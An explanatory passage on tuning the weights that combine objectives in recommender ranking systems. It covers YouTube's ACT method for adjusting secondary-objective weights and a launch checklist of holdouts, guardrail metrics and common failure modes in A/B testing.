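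When weights stay fixed, a change to the model can substantially shift the objectives they balance. YouTube's Learned Ranking Function, the network that replaced a tuned formula, at first combined secondary objectives using fixed weights. Wu and colleagues report that one change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15 per cent. After YouTube began updating the weights during training, the same change moved it by 1.46 per cent.

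The later system in *ACT* chooses weights separately for the production ranking and for each experiment. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions and records the response. For a given weight set, the system finds the item in each pair that those weights would rank first, then averages the recorded responses to those items to predict each secondary metric. It chooses the smallest weights that keep every metric above its minimum.

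In one test, engineers deliberately altered the model in a way that reduced a secondary metric, which fell by 13.40 per cent with a fixed weight and by 2.25 per cent with ACT. Routine retraining typically moves the metric by 0.8 per cent. Across 100 past tests, the predicted and actual changes in the metric had a correlation of 0.82.

ACT maintains whatever trade-off people have set, even a bad one. It needs metrics that can be measured for each item, such as whether a user liked a video, and retention can't be measured that way. A platform could use ACT to keep a weight set working as intended between long experiments, but would still need those experiments to find out whether the intended trade-off is right.

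### A launch checklist

A long holdout is the main check on retention after launch. A service with 500 million daily users that keeps 1 per cent of them on the old weights can detect a difference of about 0.06 percentage points in one day's retention. If the new weights are better by that amount, about 3,000 fewer of the 5 million people in the holdout return each day than would under the new weights. The platform should rescale the old weights whenever it retrains the prediction models.

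The holdout can miss effects that reach both groups. Its members still see posts that people made to rank well under the new weights, and they get replies from users whose feeds use those weights. If those posts are worse, retention can fall in both groups while the gap between them stays the same.

Guardrail metrics are measures that the platform won't allow to get worse, such as app crashes or reports of abuse. The platform should set their limits before seeing the results. It should also decide in advance which user groups to check, because testing ten independent groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

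| Possible failure | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Shrink the estimated gain, then test the winner on fresh users | The gain in the fresh test is well below the shrunken estimate |
| Interference | Run the test at two sizes, such as 5 and 50 per cent of users | The measured effect changes with the size of the test |
| Slow or reversing effects | Keep a random holdout for at least six months | The gap in retention narrows or changes sign |
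| Producer response | Track the quality of new posts and the number of active creators | More posts seem designed to attract the action with the largest weight, or retention falls in both groups |
| Harm that average retention hides | Set limits for blocks, reports and other guardrail metrics | A metric crosses its limit while retention still looks good |
| Harm to a minority of users | Report results for new, occasional and daily users | The average rises while one group's retention falls |
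| Changed predictions | Compare predicted and actual actions after every retraining | Their ratio shifts, or a secondary metric moves more than it usually does after retraining |
| Outdated weights | Set a date for re-estimation at launch, and bring it forward after a redesign | A small test of higher and lower weights shows that the best value has moved |
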